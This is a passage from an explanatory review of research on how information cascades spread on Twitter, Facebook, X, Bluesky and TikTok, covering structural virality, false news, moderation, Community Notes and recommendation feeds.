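In *Realistic modelling of information spread using peer-to-peer diffusion patterns* (2020), Zhou, Pei and six colleagues measured how the chance of a repost depends on how many followers the poster has and how many accounts the potential reposter follows. They used data from Twitter, Weibo and LiveJournal, a blogging site. On all three, a popular user's followers were each less likely to repost than an unpopular user's. On Twitter, having ten times as many followers reduced the chance per follower by about 44%, so the expected number of direct reposts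 rose between five- and sixfold instead of tenfold. A user who followed ten times as many accounts was about 82% less likely to repost any given message, which supports the idea that users have limited attention.

When the team simulated sharing on the real networks with these probabilities, the sizes, depths and structural virality of the cascades came much closer to the data than those from a model with a constant probability. The comparison was somewhat biased against the simpler model, because its probability came from records that left out posts nobody had reposted, which made sharing look more likely than it was. The preferred model corrected for this. Zhou and Pei also compared the overall range of scores rather than the range among cascades of the same size, so they did not solve the problem the 2016 study left open.

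People may also respond differently to an item after seeing it several times. In the 2016 model, a second exposure is as likely to succeed as the first. *Spreading dynamics of information on online social networks* (2025) cites experiments in which repeated exposure made people more willing to share, but finds more complicated patterns in naturally occurring data. *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) finds in simulations that a tipping point can appear even in a network with hubs if repeated exposures reinforce one another. The 2016 argument against tipping points may therefore not apply to items that people share only after seeing them several times.

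People may also share only content that is close to their own opinions. *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics in a Bounded-Confidence Content-Spreading Process* (2024) simulates this on networks of 2,000 people. As people became more receptive to differing opinions, structural virality first increased and then fell to a steady level. It also varied widely between runs with the same settings, the kind of diversity the 2016 model lacked. But the networks were small and had no large hubs, so it is unclear whether the same would happen on Twitter.

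Researchers can use machine learning to imitate the shapes of cascades without first explaining them. *Cascade-LSTM* (2020) describes a neural network that learns from real cascades and generates new ones. In one comparison, its cascades matched the real distribution of structural virality better than the alternatives did, but in another they matched it slightly worse. Even a perfect imitation would not explain why two items with equally large audiences can spread in different ways.

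## Later tests on false news, Facebook and recommended feeds

The 2016 findings come from links that people tweeted in 2011 and 2012. Researchers have since measured cascades about other subjects and on other platforms, and platforms have changed how they choose what to show people.

*How did Ebola information spread on twitter* (Liang, Fung and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The team bought all public tweets that mentioned Ebola between March 2014 and May 2015, selected the 192,209 original tweets with more than ten retweets, and reconstructed the cascades from the follower network, much as Goel and colleagues had done. Of the 12.4 million retweets, 91% came directly from the seed. Almost half of the cascades went no further than one step, and the mean structural virality was 2.27. The cascades averaged only about 65 retweets, which left less room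 for long chains than in the 2016 study. Some long chains still occurred, and the deepest cascade ran to 139 steps.

Retweet chains mattered more for users with few followers, whose tweets travelled beyond their own audience when someone more influential retweeted them. This fits the 2016 suggestion that petitions had high structural virality because not many accounts with very large audiences posted them.

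### False news and the effect of size

False news seemed to be a major exception to the broadcast pattern. In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) examined about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, all about claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. About two-thirds of the cascades were tweets that nobody retweeted. The Indiana team, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), later rebuilt the same cascades under different rules in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*.

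In the rest, false stories went further by every measure. True stories never spread beyond ten steps and rarely reached more than 1,000 people, whereas the deepest false ones passed 19 steps and the largest 1% of false ones reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. False stories had higher structural virality, so Vosoughi and colleagues concluded that they spread through person-to-person sharing as well as broadcasts.

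The people who spread false stories had fewer followers, so large audiences could not explain the difference. After allowing for follower numbers and other features of the original account, the researchers estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones. They suspected novelty was one reason. False stories differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

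Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, asked whether the cascades of false stories had a different shape or were simply larger. Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader, so a group with more of them will usually have a higher average depth and structural virality.

Suppose that every cascade of 100 people has a depth of 5 and every cascade of ten people has a depth of 2, whether the story is true or false. Researchers collect 20 false stories, half of which reached 100 people and half ten. They also collect 200 true stories, of which ten reached 100 people and 190 reached ten. The average depth is 3.5 for the false stories and 2.15 for the true ones, even though truth has no effect on depth at a given size. To correct for this, the researchers pair each false story with a randomly chosen true story that reached the same number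 of people. The matched true stories also have an average depth of 3.5.

When Juul and Ugander matched the real cascades this way, the differences between true and false news almost disappeared. They also applied the method to the 2016 data, where the differences between petitions, news, images and videos remained, as the original medians had suggested.

A simple model of contagion helps to interpret the two results. In *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul describes a very large population in which anyone can pass an item to anyone else. In this model, a higher reproduction number makes large cascades more common but does not change the mix of shapes among cascades of the same size.

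A cascade of three people, for example, is either a chain or a seed with two followers. If the number of people each adopter passes the item to follows a Poisson distribution with mean *r*, the probability of a chain is *r*²*e*⁻³ʳ and the probability of a seed with two followers is half that. Chains are therefore twice as common whatever the value of *r*.

The results for true and false news are what one would expect if both spread in much the same way but false news was more infectious. The estimate that people were 70% more likely to retweet false stories also fits this explanation. On this argument, petitions and videos must differ in something other than infectiousness, such as the audiences of the accounts that post them. The argument is only suggestive, because two different processes can produce similar trees. Real networks also have hubs, which can make shape depend on infectiousness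 too.

If it is right, platforms would gain little from trying to detect false news by the shape of its spread. Ugander said in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that restraining hubs or flagging long chains would slow true and false stories equally. He preferred measures that make people less likely to share false stories in particular, such as prompting them to consider accuracy first.

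### Facebook during the 2020 election

All these Twitter studies had to infer who got a post from whom. But González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, had records of which reshare button each person clicked. The team consisted of researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and outside academics, who took no pay from Meta for the project and had the final say over the paper. The study covered about 1.02 billion posts that American adults published between July 2020 and February 2021 and that were reshared at least once.

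Only 1.2% of these posts reached 100 reshares, but those 12.1 million drew 54.5% of all views. The 1.2% is not comparable with Twitter's rate of one in 4,000 because the Facebook figure leaves out posts that nobody reshared.

Most large cascades were again fairly shallow. According to the paper, most had a depth below 5, although its supplement gives a median of 5 for those with at least 100 reshares. Their median structural virality was 3.1, close to the Twitter figure for small news cascades. Large cascades that began with a user's post had a median depth of 9, compared with 4 for those that began with a *Page*, an account type used by celebrities, politicians and companies.

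Click records also contain errors. If Ben reshares Ana's post and Carla sees it through Ben, she may still click the button on Ana's original, and the data will show two people resharing directly from Ana. This makes cascades look more like broadcasts. People who copy and paste a post start a new tree. The records also left out users under 18 or outside the United States, which left gaps in about 49% of the trees. The researchers bridged these gaps with the shortest possible connection. Trees with gaps had a median score of 3.35, against 2.83 for the others.

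Posts that fact-checkers had rated false were very different. González-Bailón and colleagues matched them with other posts by size, following Juul and Ugander, and the differences remained:

| Large cascades, matched by size | Median depth | Median breadth | Median structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 11 | 53 | 7.36 |
| Political posts | 4 | 150 | 2.65 |
| All posts | 5 | 132 | 3.15 |

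Misinformation also spread more slowly than other posts, the opposite of what Vosoughi and colleagues had found on Twitter.

The two matched comparisons test slightly different things. Juul and Ugander compared false stories with true stories that fact-checkers had also examined. In the Facebook study, researchers compared about 114,000 large false cascades with posts that mostly had no rating, because fact-checkers had rated only about 2,000 large cascades true. Stories that fact-checkers examine may differ from ordinary posts even when they are true.

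### Moderation and follower limits

González-Bailón and colleagues attribute the unusual shape of misinformation cascades mainly to Facebook's rules. If a Page received two "strikes" for misinformation within 90 days, or a Group received three, Facebook reduced the visibility of its later posts. Ordinary users did not face the same penalties. They started 89% of the large misinformation cascades, and their posts had to travel through longer chains because they rarely had as large an audience as a Page.

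The explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not test it directly because the rule stayed the same throughout the period. People who share misinformation may also prefer to post to friends. Misinformation cascades were still deeper and more viral after the researchers controlled for whether a user, Page or Group had started them, so the type of account does not explain the whole difference. Facebook extended the penalties to users in 2021, and the researchers suggest checking whether the long chains then disappeared.

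Changes over time are further evidence that moderation limited the spread of misinformation. Between July and the start of December 2020, the number of large misinformation cascades fell by about 90%, compared with 30% for all large cascades. Views of misinformation dropped almost to zero just before the election, when interest in politics should have been at its height. The number of cascades then rose about tenfold in December, as Facebook withdrew its emergency election measures. But the decline began in July, well before the main emergency measures in October, and Meta did not give the academics a full record of what it had changed, so the timing doesn't show which measures were responsible.

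Limits on audience size have a more obvious effect. Facebook allowed a user at most 5,000 friends, and the median user had 273. Pages could have any number of followers, and CNN's had about 40 million. Twitter set no limit on followers, which the Facebook researchers think explains why its cascades were so broad. They don't think misinformation inherently spreads in a particular shape. High structural virality may therefore depend more on who was allowed to broadcast than on how contagious a message was.

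### Counting views

Most people on social media look at posts without resharing them, and an adoption tree omits these viewers. Suppose a Page with a million followers and an ordinary user each start a cascade of 100 reshares. If 300,000 of the Page's followers see its post, the Page's cascade will probably reach far more people than the user's, because 100 users with 273 friends each could show the post to at most 27,300 people.

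The Facebook data show the same imbalance. Among large cascades, 24.4% of those started by Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2% of those started by users. For misinformation, the figures were 10.6% and 2.7%. Users started most of the false posts, but a false post from a Page typically reached more people. For posts of all kinds, similar shares of Page cascades (1.8%) and user cascades (1.9%) passed a million views, so chains could occasionally get as many views as the largest broadcasts.

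At least one earlier study of online diffusion had data on views, although González-Bailón and colleagues write that earlier studies lacked them. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) covers 98 large Facebook cascades from 2014 to 2016, whose 117 million posts received more than 4 billion views, or roughly 34 per post. These were a small selection of very successful cascades, whereas the 2020 data let researchers compare views across almost everything that people reshared.

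### When the platform chooses the audience

In 2020, apart from advertisements, a Facebook feed contained only posts from a user's friends and from the accounts, Pages and Groups they followed. Many feeds no longer work this way. Citing a March 2023 post on Twitter's engineering blog, DeVerna and colleagues report that at least half of the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) comes from accounts the user does not follow. They also report that people spend only 7% of their time on Instagram and 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends, based on a brief Meta filed in August 2025 in a case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission. The remaining time includes content from accounts that people chose to follow as well as recommendations.

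Recommendations make it harder to say what a broadcast is. Suppose Ana has 200 followers, but the platform shows her video to 100,000 strangers, and 1,000 of them repost it. If researchers link each repost to the post the person clicked to share, they will record an almost perfect broadcast with a score just under 2. Because none of the 1,000 people followed anyone who had posted the video, the 2016 rules would instead count each of them as the seed of a separate cascade that spread no further.

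Neither description is quite right, because the strangers did not find the video independently and Ana had no large audience of her own. The platform showed them the video, perhaps because earlier viewers had watched to the end or pressed "like". If so, those viewers helped the video reach other people without reposting it, and the adoption tree has no link for that kind of influence.

This problem affects the most detailed recent study of cascade shape on X, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025). The study followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. Users had proposed a fact-checking note for each post, but X displayed notes on only 6,757. The researchers compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted average of posts that had no displayed note and had developed similarly until its note appeared.

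In the 48 hours after a note appeared, a post gained 46.1% fewer reposts than the comparison predicted. Over the post's whole life the reduction was smaller, at 11.6%, because many notes appeared after most of the sharing. Average depth fell from 16.61 to 15.87, and average structural virality fell from 6.19 to 5.95.

The researchers also compared posts whose cascades had grown by similar amounts, to allow for the difference in size. Posts with notes still had lower depth and structural virality, but about the same breadth. If a note just made everyone less willing to repost, the simple contagion model would predict no change in shape at a given size. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that notes have more influence on people who receive a post through a chain of reposts than on the author's own followers, who may share the author's views.

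An average score of about 6 looks high compared with the 2016 figures for images and videos, but these posts were disputed, and a few long chains can raise an average considerably. Broadcasts still accounted for much of the spread. The cascades with notes averaged 1,975 reposts, and their largest generation, often the first, averaged 1,388.

Slaughter and colleagues assumed, as the 2016 study had, that people repost from accounts they follow, so the links may be wrong for anyone who was shown a post as a recommendation. This error should affect posts with and without notes similarly, so the estimated effect of a note is probably more reliable than the scores themselves. Views fell by only 13.5% after a note appeared, much less than reposts did.

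Bluesky, a newer service similar to Twitter, has public data on reposts, but these credit every repost to the original author, so every cascade would look like a perfect broadcast. DeVerna and colleagues estimated who had reposted from whom in cascades from March 2024. Their estimates generally credited the most reposted accounts with less influence and people further down the chains with more. They used the data to study influential users and communities rather than structural virality.

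Recommendations matter even more on TikTok. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) describe the "For You" feed as depending almost entirely on how each user interacts with videos. They tested the feed with automated accounts that had different interests and found that it increasingly favoured videos matching those interests.

*Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality* (2026) reports a simulation of a TikTok-like service. When the simulated feed ranked messages by popularity instead of showing the newest first, the typical audience for messages that anyone saw rose from about 10 users to 4,563, and exposure became concentrated on far fewer messages. Average reshares per message rose from 1.2 to 39. A few messages thus reached a mass audience without needing an author with many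 followers or a long chain of reshares.

Neither TikTok study traced who passed a video to whom. González-Bailón and colleagues expect that broadcasting may become even more important on such services, but also harder to separate from viral spread. To separate the two, researchers would need to know why the platform showed a video to each viewer, as well as who reposted it.
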